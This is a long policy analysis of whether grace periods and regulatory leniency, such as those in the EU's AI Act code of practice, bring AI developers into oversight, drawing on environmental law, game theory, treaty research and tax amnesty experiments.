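# Grace periods and regulatory forbearance as ways to bring reluctant AI developers under oversight

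## What a grace period is and how to tell whether it worked

In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Companies that signed would have until August 2026 before the Commission punished them for not fully complying with the EU's AI Act. More than twenty signed. The offer raises a question that regulators of pollution, banking and personal data have faced for decades: does a lenient start lead firms to comply fully later, or do the rules stay lenient?

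New rules upset plans and investments that firms made under the old ones, so lawmakers often soften the change. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, surveyed how American environmental law does this. He found that nearly all rules that prescribe a technology soften the change, because firms need time to install equipment. Rules that only require firms to disclose information usually do not, because they cost less to follow.

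### Five kinds of leniency

A *grace period* is a stated time during which a rule applies but the regulator punishes breaches less or not at all. Many leases contain one. If rent is due on the first and the late fee starts on the fifth, a tenant who pays on the third has broken the lease but owes nothing extra.

*Forbearance* is a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule that it could enforce, with or without a stated end. When the regulator names an end date, forbearance is effectively a grace period. During the Obama administration, for example, federal agencies announced that they would temporarily not enforce certain parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, to give the public time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* discusses how courts treat such delays. In American telecommunications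 law, as the legal scholar Deacon explains, forbearance has a narrower meaning, which is the Federal Communications Commission's statutory power to strip parts of the Communications Act of legal force. This report uses the broader sense, in which the rule stays in force but the regulator doesn't enforce it.

A *phase-in* is a schedule, usually written into the rule, that raises requirements in steps to their full level. The Clean Water Act gave American factories until July 1977 to reach one level of pollution control and until July 1983 to reach a stricter one. A factory that met only the first level in 1980 was complying with the law, whereas a firm that uses a grace period is breaking a rule without penalty.

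*Grandfathering* exempts those already operating when a rule is introduced, either temporarily or permanently. American emission standards for lawnmowers apply to new machines, and Huber points out that the owner of an old one can run it for as long as it lasts.

A *cure period* is a fixed time after a warning in which a firm can fix a breach and avoid a penalty. Connecticut's data privacy law at first gave businesses 60 days from the notice, but McGuireWoods' *State AGs Step Up Enforcement* (2025) records that this right ended on January 1, 2025. Other American states chose 30 or 90 days, and several of them also set an end date, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025). Because a cure period starts only after a warning, a firm can do nothing until a letter comes. NAI's *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws*, from an advertising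 industry association, explains that making the period temporary gives firms mild treatment while they get ready, then removes the option to wait for the letter.

One law can combine several of these. The AI Act takes effect in stages, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists dates running to August 2028. Companies that signed the code also get a grace period. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which is grandfathering with an end date.

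### Leniency for everyone and leniency for joiners

Most of these examples give leniency to everyone the rule covers. Only *conditional leniency*, which goes just to firms that sign up for something, can recruit firms into oversight.

A year without penalties gives firms a reason to join a voluntary scheme only if non-members don't get it too. Suppose joining costs a firm €10 million more than staying out, in staff, audits and unwanted commitments, and a year without penalties is worth €15 million to it. If the regulator gives that year only to members, the firm gains €5 million by joining. If the regulator gives it to everybody, the firm has the €15 million either way, and joining still costs €10 million. Universal leniency may be useful in other ways, such as weakening opposition to a new law or keeping small firms from leaving the market.

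Firms have a reason to join a scheme when it treats them better than firms outside it, and a regulator can widen that gap by being more lenient with members or stricter with outsiders. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission (2025) warned that providers outside the code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The gap also depends on outsiders expecting enforcement, because a year without penalties is no benefit to a firm that expects none anyway.

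American endangered species law contains an older bargain of this type. Under the Clinton administration's "No Surprises" rule, the government promised landowners who accepted limits on their land use that it would add no further limits for a stated term. Huber reports terms of thirty, fifty and even a hundred years, which are so long that it is hard to call the leniency a transition.

A regulator who offers conditional leniency gives up some stringency, supposedly for a time, to gain participation. *Participation* is how many of the relevant firms or states join, weighted by how much they matter. An AI scheme with twenty small members and no frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would have low participation. *Stringency* is how much a rule demands beyond what firms would do anyway, and how firmly the regulator enforces it.

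### What can happen afterwards

The regulator hopes that firms will join, prepare, and comply in full when the leniency ends. The result may instead be *lasting softening*, in which the leniency is extended or made permanent, or a weaker rule replaces the original.

America's coal-fired power plants are the notorious case. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict limits for new plants and exempted existing ones until their owners modified them. Lawmakers had evidence that many of the old plants were near the end of their lives. But controls on new plants were expensive, so owners kept the old ones running, and the parties fought for decades over what counted as a modification. Huber concludes that ending an exemption on a calendar date leaves little to argue about, whereas ending it on an event the firm controls gives the firm a reason and a means to delay that event.

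Relaxed rules can also stay in place without anyone deciding that they should. A 1976 law on hazardous waste let existing facilities operate under relaxed standards until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled on their permits. Thousands of applications piled up, and the relaxed standards lasted for years.

Firms may also join, benefit from the leniency and leave before the full requirements apply. The EU code makes this possible because a company that has signed all or part of it may withdraw at any time. The AI Act would still bind the company, but the regulator would have been lenient without keeping it in the code.

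Four questions tell these outcomes apart, and a study or case history is useful here so far as it answers at least one of them:

1. Did the leniency bring in firms that would have stayed out?
2. Did they comply by the deadline?
3. Did the deadline hold?
4. Did the content of the rule survive?

Recruitment is the easiest of these to misjudge, because a list of members can seem to show that the grace period worked. Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means under the EU code*, reported that the Commission first denied that there was a grace period and later confirmed it, and that internal documents showed it was an incentive to sign. Bertuzzi wrote that it "might have helped" secure OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. That caution is justified, because the documents establish what the Commission intended, but the companies could have had other reasons to sign. Kroet (2025),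 in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*, reported that AI providers had asked for a grace period because they lacked time to comply. That makes it more likely that the offer mattered to them, but a company that wanted more time might still have signed without it.

Whether a deadline held is a separate question from whether the regulated parties complied. Federal rules gave owners of existing underground storage tanks until December 22, 1998 to upgrade or close them, with fines of up to $11,000 a day for tanks that stayed in use without the upgrade. That deadline was not extended, yet in 2001 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, estimated that more than a quarter of the tanks did not comply with the regulations, and some states were not inspecting as EPA rules required. Under the Clean Water Act, Congress moved the 1983 deadline to March 1989, but only in 1987, more than three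 years after the original date had passed.

When a deadline slips without consequence, firms have less reason to believe later deadlines, including those in other rules. But Huber notes that firms facing a date they cannot shift later will lobby for a very late one at the start. A deadline that held may therefore have required little of anyone, so judging it requires knowing how stringent the rule was.

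A rule can take effect on time but with weaker requirements, so its content needs to be checked separately from its date. In the coal case the requirement stayed in the statute throughout, but the dispute over the word "modification" determined how many plants it covered. The AI Act's dates have so far only partly held. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The date for general-purpose models held, and on August 24, 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises their providers, sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

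### Why joiners need a comparison group

Suppose that two years after a lenient scheme opens, 80 percent of its members' sites meet the standard and 50 percent of non-members' sites do. The scheme may not have caused that 30-point gap, because the firms that joined may have been the ones already close to the standard, which had little to change. This would be a *selection effect*, a difference between joiners and non-joiners that existed before anyone joined and that an observer can mistake for an effect of joining.

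London's water supply in the 1850s shows both the problem and a way around it. An Act of 1852 banned water companies from drawing from the tidal, sewage-laden stretch of the Thames after August 1855, unless they obtained an extension. The Lambeth company had already moved its intake upriver by January 1852. The Southwark and Vauxhall company was still pumping from the dirty stretch when cholera returned in 1853 and 1854. The Act did not cause Lambeth's early compliance, because the company had decided to move in 1847, five years before it became law.

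The households, by contrast, fell into two groups "without their choice", as the physician John Snow wrote of 300,000 people in sixteen districts where the two companies' pipes ran down the same streets. Both companies supplied rich and poor, so a difference in deaths was unlikely to come from a difference in the people. Snow traced 642 cholera deaths in the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, 509 of them in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 93 in houses supplied by Lambeth. *Historiographical Unpacking*, a study of Snow's working methods, explains that he could not complete his argument until he knew how many houses each company served. Counts of violations among members of a scheme must likewise be compared with the number of members.

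A firm that signs up for lenient treatment has made a choice, like the Lambeth company and unlike its customers. The remedy is to compare the firms that joined with firms that are as similar as possible but never received the offer. Ideally a lottery would decide which firms get the offer, but regulators seldom hold one, and existing groups of firms usually differ from the start.

Difference-in-differences is the usual way to handle that. It compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group, so the two don't have to start at the same level. *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow’s 1854 South London ‘Grand Experiment’* credits Snow with the first use of the method. The textbook chapter *Difference-in-differences* reduces it to "four averages and three subtractions". Applying it to the invented scheme above takes only two more numbers, the two groups' shares before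 the offer.

| Sites meeting the standard | Before the offer | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Non-members | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

Members improved by 20 points and non-members by 10, so the estimated effect of the scheme is 20 − 10 = 10 points. The raw gap of 30 points is three times that estimate because 20 of those points existed before the offer. Looking only at members would have given an effect of 20 points, which includes the 10 points that non-members also gained.

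The estimate is only as good as one assumption. Write $D$ for the true effect, $T_M$ for the change members would have made without the scheme, and $T_N$ for the change non-members made. The calculation then yields

$$(D + T_M) - T_N = D + (T_M - T_N),$$

which equals $D$ only if the two groups would have moved alike. Jakiela (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences*, a set of lecture notes, splits this into two conditions: whatever made the groups different must stay constant over time, and outside events must hit both equally. The method therefore removes a fixed head start and nothing else.

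The first condition can easily fail when firms choose whether to join a lenient scheme. If the members signed because they had already ordered new equipment that would have brought them to 75 percent anyway, the true effect is 5 points, but the method still gives 10. The method can also understate the effect if the firms that most want leniency are in trouble and their compliance was about to fall. Researchers usually check whether the groups were moving in step for several years before the offer. That helps, but it cannot rule out that a firm signed because it expected to change course.

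When firms sign in different years, a simple regression can use early signers as the comparison group for late ones, although the scheme is already affecting the early signers. *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* (Sutton, Francetic and colleagues, 2026) discusses this difficulty and several others.

Comparing members with non-members cannot show whether a grace period recruited firms, because membership is the outcome in question. Measuring recruitment requires comparing how many firms joined among those that received the offer and among similar firms that did not. Comparing firms also helps little in judging whether the deadline held or the rule's content survived. There is usually only one rule with one history, so the evidence is the record of what legislators and regulators did with it. The Commission made its 2025 offer to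 every provider of general-purpose models at once, which left no group without the offer to compare with the signatories. The companies that declined to sign are not a substitute, because they had their own reasons for declining.

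## What theory predicts about joining, complying and tightening

A developer deciding whether to sign a voluntary code weighs the burdens of signing against those of staying out. A worked example with invented numbers shows that the parts of an offer that bring developers in differ from the parts that keep them there.

### One developer's choice over five years

Suppose a frontier developer plans five years ahead and chooses the option with the lowest total cost. The figures here are invented. Staying outside the code costs the developer €8 million a year, because the regulator questions and inspects outsiders more closely. Full compliance inside the code costs €10 million a year. A grace year costs only €2 million, because the developer meets the code's easier requirements and pays no penalty for skipping the rest.

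With no leniency, joining costs 50 over five years and staying out costs 40, so the developer stays out. Now suppose the regulator offers a grace year, the developer can't leave once it has joined, and it is certain that full enforcement will start in year two. Joining then costs 2 + (4 × 10) = 42, so the developer still stays out. Joining costs 6 less than staying out in the grace year, but 2 more in each of the four later years.

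Doubt about the deadline changes the answer. If the developer thinks the leniency has an even chance of lasting all five years, joining costs 10 if it lasts and 42 if it doesn't. The average is 26, so the developer joins. Far less doubt would be enough. If $p$ is the chance that the leniency lasts, the expected cost of joining is

$$10p + 42(1 - p) = 42 - 32p,$$

which drops below 40 once $p$ passes 1/16. A developer that sees a 7 percent chance of the deadline never arriving has a reason to sign.

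| What the developer expects | Cost if it joins | Cost if it stays out | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 50 | 40 | Stays out |
| Grace year, deadline certain to hold | 42 | 40 | Stays out |
| Grace year, even chance that leniency lasts | 26 | 40 | Joins |
| Grace year, free to leave afterwards | 34 | 40 | Joins, then leaves |
| Grace year cuts the cost of full compliance to 7 | 30 | 40 | Joins and stays |
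| No leniency, scrutiny of outsiders raised to 11 | 50 | 55 | Joins and stays |

A grace period can therefore attract the most developers when they least expect it to end. A long list of signatories may mean that they expect to comply or that they expect never to have to, and the regulator can't tell which from the list. To recruit this developer with a deadline it meant to keep, a regulator could offer two grace years, which would bring the cost of joining to 34. It would give up a second year of enforcement, but everyone would know that in advance.

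Developers are also more willing to join if they are free to leave. The developer joins for the first year, when joining costs 2, then leaves and pays 8 a year for the other four, for a total of 34. The regulator gets one year of partial compliance. The EU code allows developers to join and leave in this way.

Regulators hope that a year of preparation will make full compliance cheaper. If the annual cost falls to 7, joining costs 2 + (4 × 7) = 30, and the developer stays even if it is free to leave, because compliance costs 7 a year and being outside costs 8.

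But preparation is rarely free. Suppose it costs an extra 6 during the grace year and then saves 3 in each of the next four years. A developer that can't leave and is sure the deadline will hold spends 6 to save 12. If it thinks the deadline has less than a 50% chance of holding, its expected saving falls below 6 and it doesn't prepare. A developer that is free to leave doesn't prepare even if it is sure the deadline will hold. It compares paying 7 a year inside with paying 8 outside, so preparing would save it only 4 over the four years, less than the 6 it costs. Doubt about the deadline and the freedom to leave therefore help to recruit developers but also weaken their incentive to prepare.

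Raising the cost of staying out can bring a developer in without leniency. If scrutiny of outsiders costs 11 a year, staying out costs 55 over five years, and the developer joins. It also has no reason to leave later, because full compliance costs only 10 a year. Leniency can determine whether a developer joins, but whether it stays depends on how the cost of full compliance compares with the cost of being outside.

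This simplified example assumes that the developer knows its costs, doesn't care about its reputation and weighs year five as heavily as year one. A company that looked only three years ahead would accept the grace year even if the deadline were certain, since joining would cost it 22 and staying out would cost it 24. The regulator also needs the legal powers and staff to make staying out cost 8 a year, let alone 11.

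### Why a regulator may not keep its own deadline

The example treats the end of leniency as a matter of chance, but the regulator decides it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explained why a competent and well-meaning government may abandon its own plan. The best policy to announce in advance may no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes, a problem called *time inconsistency*.

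One of their illustrations is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but if houses already stand on it, the government should protect them with dams and levees. If the government announced that it would never build any, people who believed it would live elsewhere. But people can see that protecting the houses will be sensible once there are enough of them, so they build there anyway, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

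Developers that reach a deadline unprepared are like those householders. The regulator can either punish several large companies, perhaps driving them out of the code, or extend the leniency. If extending does less harm at that point, a regulator that cares only about the public will extend, so developers that foresaw this had no reason to prepare. The number of unprepared developers also matters, because a regulator would be unlikely to extend the deadline for one ordinary company, just as a government would be unlikely to build a levee for one house. In frontier AI, though, a single developer might be important enough to win an extension for everyone.

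Kydland and Prescott state the problem for two periods. In terms of a grace period, let $x_1$ be how much firms prepare during it, $x_2$ what they do after it, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ how strictly the regulator enforces in each period, and $S$ the benefit to society. Firms look ahead, so their preparation depends on the enforcement they expect: $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Their later conduct is $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. A regulator that decides afresh at the deadline takes $x_1$ as given and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

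$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

A regulator that could bind itself at the start would choose $\pi_2$ so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

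A regulator that sets its enforcement policy in advance should count the effect of expected enforcement on firms' preparation, multiplied by the value of that preparation. At the deadline, firms have either prepared or they haven't, so a regulator deciding then has no reason to count that effect. The two policies are the same only if expected enforcement doesn't change preparation or preparation has no value.

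The argument holds even if officials are competent and act in good faith. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed how surprising it was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests. Officials can also have worse motives, as some supervisors of America's failing savings banks did in the 1980s.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. If changes to a grace period were delayed in the same way, an extension adopted just before the deadline would take effect almost two years after it, too late to help anyone who was unprepared.

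Binding the regulator is a problem when a deadline turns out to be wrong, for instance because the technical standards that firms need are late. Kydland and Prescott note that a policy can depend on observable events, so a law could name in advance the events that justify an extension. As with the coal plants, that fails if the firms control the events, such as by sitting on the body that writes the standards.

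The two-period version also leaves out reputation. A regulator that will apply many rules to the same firms damages its reputation by extending the first deadline, so it has a reason to enforce that deadline. This reason is weaker if officials don't expect to be in office when the later rules arrive.

### Starting gently with sanctions in reserve

A regulator can also start gently without promising anyone a year free of penalties. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued for combining persuasion with sanctions, drawing partly on game theory. Their model has two well-known elements, a pyramid and a strategy called tit-for-tat.

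The pyramid orders a regulator's responses from mildest to harshest. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes how enforcement always begins at the wide base, where officials talk to firms and appeal to their sense of responsibility. If persuasion fails, officials move up to harsher measures, with coercion as the last resort. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator cooperates first, then answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with punishment. A regulator that punishes at once spends money on firms that would have complied anyway and may lose their goodwill, while one that only persuades gives unwilling firms nothing to fear. A regulator avoids both problems by starting with persuasion and letting firms see that it can escalate.

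This supports a gentle start, but only partly supports a grace period. Under the pyramid, regulators escalate in response to a firm's conduct, whereas a grace period ends on a set date. A regulator following the pyramid would sanction a company that was doing nothing, even three months into a lenient year. It might also keep talking, after the deadline, to a company that had tried hard and fallen short.

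Conditional leniency is a reward for signing, and Braithwaite was also sceptical of rewards. *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002) argued that they work better in markets than in regulation. In most markets, a firm competes for a reward because rivals can take it away by doing better. Regulatory power is usually not contested in this way, and firms are more inclined to look for ways to game the reward, as a developer does when it joins for the lenient year and then leaves. Braithwaite concluded that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation. This fits the last row of the table, where higher costs of staying outside lead the developer to join without any leniency.

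The enforcement pyramid needs a regulator that can tell cooperation from defection and has the means to respond. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, tested theories of enforcement against the difficulties regulators face in practice. One government department deployed its staff and resources so inflexibly that it had trouble adjusting its inspections. A regulator like that can start gently but will struggle to escalate. An AI regulator that can't examine a developer's safety work won't know which response is warranted.

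The pyramid also conflicts with Kydland and Prescott because it gives officials discretion at every step, and one more conversation may always look better than a sanction. Each decision to keep talking can be reasonable, and together they can amount to indefinite forbearance. One compromise leaves officials free to choose how they respond to small failures but fixes in advance the date or failure that must trigger a sanction. That protects the deadline but gives up some of the pyramid's flexibility.

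Escalation is even harder in a voluntary scheme, because a signatory of a code can avoid the next step by withdrawing. A factory owner facing a fine would have to close the factory to avoid it. The threat of escalation therefore works on signatories only if the regulator can put at least as much pressure on companies outside the code.

### Whether broad membership makes rules shallow

When there are many potential members, a demanding scheme may attract fewer of them than an undemanding one. Researchers who study treaties call this the tradeoff between breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of members, which is close to participation as defined earlier but without the weighting. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The paper treats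 enforcement separately, so depth corresponds only to the part of stringency that concerns how demanding the rules are.

Nobody can compel a sovereign state to join a treaty. Barrett (1999) likens problems such as overfishing of migratory tuna, pollution of the Black Sea and climate change to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, but all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. A treaty on such a problem has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer staying in to leaving.

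A simplified example with invented numbers shows how restrictive that is. Ten countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one making it. No country cuts alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 3. Treaty members count the benefits to one another, so cutting becomes worthwhile with four members, when each gets 4 × 3 = 12 at a cost of 10. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting and it would lose its net gain of 2, so it stays. A fifth country would have a net gain of 15 − 10 = 5 if it joined, but it gets 12 by staying out. The treaty therefore settles at four members and produces a total net gain of 80, compared with 200 if all ten countries cut. With a hundred countries it still settles at four members, and it produces 1,160 out of a possible 29,000, or 4 percent.

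Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion with two fuller models. The first determines the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders together. In the second, countries interact repeatedly and can punish defectors, but time inconsistency limits them to punishments they wouldn't want to renegotiate away when the time came. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

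Barrett assumes there is no outside enforcer. That is true for states but only partly true for companies in the EU, because the AI Act binds a developer whether or not it signs the code. An international agreement on frontier AI would be much closer to Barrett's case. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that treaties without an outside enforcer need to enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could penalize countries that stay out, but Barrett doubted that other countries would regard strong restrictions as credible or legitimate.

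#### High compliance with shallow rules

States comply well with most of the treaties they sign, which is surprising if self-enforcing treaties are so hard to sustain. Scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school found this encouraging. They argued that states break treaties mainly because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply or their circumstances have changed, so help and transparency work better than punishment.

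Downs and colleagues answered with the story of a school board member who finds that orchestras whose rehearsals have been cut by 75 percent make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras with little time to rehearse choose easier pieces. States likewise seldom negotiate treaties that they expect members to break, so high compliance may only mean that a treaty required little. The 1979 SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, required real cuts in missile launchers and bombers, yet allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

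A model of two states negotiating tariff cuts shows why deeper rules need more enforcement. Each state charges a tariff of 100 percent, and the two can agree to cut it. Either would gain by cheating while the other kept its word, but the other can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a while. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut larger than 37.19 percent. That exact figure depends on the model's payoffs and its 5 percent interest rate, but the pattern holds whenever temptation rises faster than benefit.

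The history of oil tankers fits the model well. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 negotiators changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could turn away or detain ships without a certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, although the new tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and operators could no longer profit from breaking the rule.

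The two schools disagree about why firms fail to comply, which matters for grace periods. An extra year helps firms that lack staff, guidance or equipment, but it only postpones the breach by firms that could comply and gain by not doing so. In the five-year example, time solves the problem if the cost of compliance falls from 10 to 7, but not if it stays at 10. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but they point out that policymakers have little control over such changes. They also admit not knowing whether states must choose between a demanding treaty and one with many members.

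#### Starting with a few committed members

Two years later the same three scholars proposed a way around the problem in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. An agreement would begin with the states that want deep cooperation and admit others as they become willing. They wrote that agreements "that start out small will tend to become deeper". Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives a simple version of the reasoning. Eleven states are ranked from lowest to highest by how much pollution they want to emit, and the members of a treaty vote on a single limit. If all eleven join, they adopt the limit the sixth state prefers. If only the first five join, they adopt the third state's preferred limit, which is much stricter.

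A treaty with a stricter limit can leave total pollution higher if fewer states join. Suppose the eleven states would emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units without a treaty, for a total of 66, and that states wanting to emit less than the limit still do so. A treaty of all eleven with a limit of 6 cuts the total to 51. A treaty of the five greenest with a limit of 3 cuts it only to 63, because the heaviest polluters stay outside. If the other six later accept the limit of 3, the total falls to 30. Starting with the small treaty therefore reduces pollution more than the broad one only if enough outsiders join later, and until then pollution is higher.

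This is a serious weakness for a scheme that most needs the largest polluters, or the developers of the most capable models. The voting model also assumes that the losing states abide by the vote. Gilligan points out that they can refuse to sign, so the five states that would emit more than 6 units might not have accepted the broad treaty's limit.

Small coalitions have better prospects for growth in some later models. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that when members cooperate only partly, a small initial coalition can become large over time. However, there is a tradeoff between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

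#### Different duties for different members

Gilligan objects mainly to the single limit. If everybody must accept the same duty, a reluctant member weakens it for all. Allowing different duties lets the reluctant member accept a light one while the committed members keep their stricter ones.

In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty that lists a limit for each state it invites, and the others accept or reject it. In one numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6.

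| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty of all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The treaty that includes the reluctant state is broader and deeper. The fifth state cuts by only a third, but that cut benefits the others so much that three of them accept much stricter limits in return.

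The result depends on the assumption that a single refusal blocks the treaty for that round. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from everyone else's cuts while making none, but it joins because refusing only prolongs the talks. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state. The assumption fits a code of practice even less well, because a code goes ahead no matter who declines. The model also leaves out competition between members. In it, a state that cuts its emissions doesn't lose business to a neighbour with a lighter duty, whereas a developer that delays a release for safety tests might lose customers to a rival that doesn't have to run them.

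Unequal duties also take work to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes the resulting trade-off. A single agreement for all states wastes incentives because it gives the same terms to states with high and low compliance costs. Separate agreements avoid that waste but require much more negotiation. A uniform grace period also wastes incentives, since some of the companies that receive it would have signed without it.

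Gilligan cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which set different duties for different members and showed no sign of a tradeoff between breadth and depth. When it took effect in 1989, its members accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of the main chemicals. But Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that it mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make. If that is right, the treaty was broad partly because it was shallow at the start, and it is little help in judging whether different duties can make a demanding treaty broad.

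The EU faced a tradeoff between broad membership and deep cooperation over its shared currency. Countries that share a currency must share one monetary policy, and member states argued about whether a "hard core" should go ahead while the others waited. Gilligan suggests the EU may have avoided the tradeoff in some other areas by letting countries recognise one another's rules instead of adopting identical ones.

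A treaty's depth has several parts, including how specific its obligations are, and a treaty can be deep in one part and shallow in another. This complicates any test of whether depth reduces participation, and Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the simple tradeoff probably misleading for that reason. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* separates what members agree to do on paper from how much their behaviour changes. A grace period lowers the second without changing the first, so a code can look demanding and still require almost nothing of its members in its first year.

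Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the tradeoff appears when a large group of states negotiates its first trade agreement, because their preferences differ most then. They expect no such tradeoff in follow-up agreements. If the same is true of AI oversight, a broad first code would have to be modest, and its value would depend on whether a stricter one followed.

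## What experiments show about amnesties, gradual starts and extra inspections

If the five-year example is right, doubt about a deadline attracts firms and then discourages them from preparing. Tax amnesties are the closest thing to a controlled test of this. A tax amnesty gives people a limited time to settle unpaid tax on easier terms. Unlike a grace period for a new rule, it forgives people for breaking a rule that others obeyed. But in both cases people have to guess whether the leniency will be repeated and how strict enforcement will be afterwards.

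### Amnesties in the laboratory

Fonseca and Myles, in *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*, describe the usual design of these experiments. Students receive an income in each of many rounds and choose how much of it to declare. The experimenter audits some of them, fines those who declared too little, and pays everyone in cash at the end. Because the experimenter controls the rules, they can add an amnesty and leave everything else unchanged.

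Alm, McKee and Beck (1990), in *Amazing Grace*, ran the first well-known tax amnesty experiment and found that average compliance fell after the amnesty. Torgler and Schaltegger (2004), in *Tax Amnesty and Political Participation*, explain that participants who had complied well before the amnesty continued to do so, while those who had complied moderately declared less. Participants also became more likely to expect another amnesty, although the experiment's "government" had stressed that there would be no more.

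An amnesty by itself lowered compliance, but stricter enforcement reversed the drop. Alm and colleagues found that tougher enforcement produced higher compliance when it came with an amnesty than when it didn't. This is the best experimental evidence for a lenient start, because it suggests that leniency can make later enforcement more effective. But a regulator that offers leniency and then fails to tighten enforcement may do worse than one that never offered it.

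The fall in compliance fits the theory in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties* (Malik and Schwab, 1991), which models people who file a tax return and may later wish they had been more honest. In the model, the more likely a future amnesty is, the less income they report at first.

Torgler and Schaltegger's own experiment had 122 participants, 68 in Switzerland and 54 in Costa Rica, who each received 200 "lab dollars" in each of 25 rounds. Some could vote on whether to hold an amnesty, and they generally voted against it. Compliance rose after the vote only when participants had been able to discuss the question first. Torgler and Schaltegger think the discussion created a sense of civic duty, but suggest that participants may also have wanted to avoid stricter enforcement. The evidence is weak because the 122 participants were spread over several treatments, and the gain came from discussing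 the amnesty rather than from the amnesty itself.

### Amnesties in real tax systems

Alm and Beck (1993), in *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, studied Colorado's tax collections before and after its 1985 amnesty. They concluded that a typical amnesty was unlikely to raise much new revenue or to harm voluntary compliance. But Colorado also stepped up enforcement after the amnesty, which could have hidden a fall in collections caused by the amnesty itself. Other American states also followed amnesties with tougher enforcement, which makes the two effects hard to separate in state records. Leonard and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy*, describe state programmes in which penalties fell temporarily and then rose above their old level.

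For *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (2023), Gil, Holz and colleagues worked with the Dominican Republic's tax authority during an amnesty that let debtors settle known tax debts by paying 70 percent of them. In October 2020 the authority sent messages to a random selection of 125,450 debtors, of whom 56,766 were firms. One group got no message, one got a plain reminder, and three got a reminder with an extra paragraph.

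| Message | Share that joined | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | $1,925 |
| Reminder | 19.3% | $1,944 |
| Reminder and appeal to help during the pandemic | 19.0% | $2,126 |
| Reminder and warning that this was the last chance | 19.4% | $2,086 |
| Reminder and warning of possible prison | 19.7% | $2,416 |

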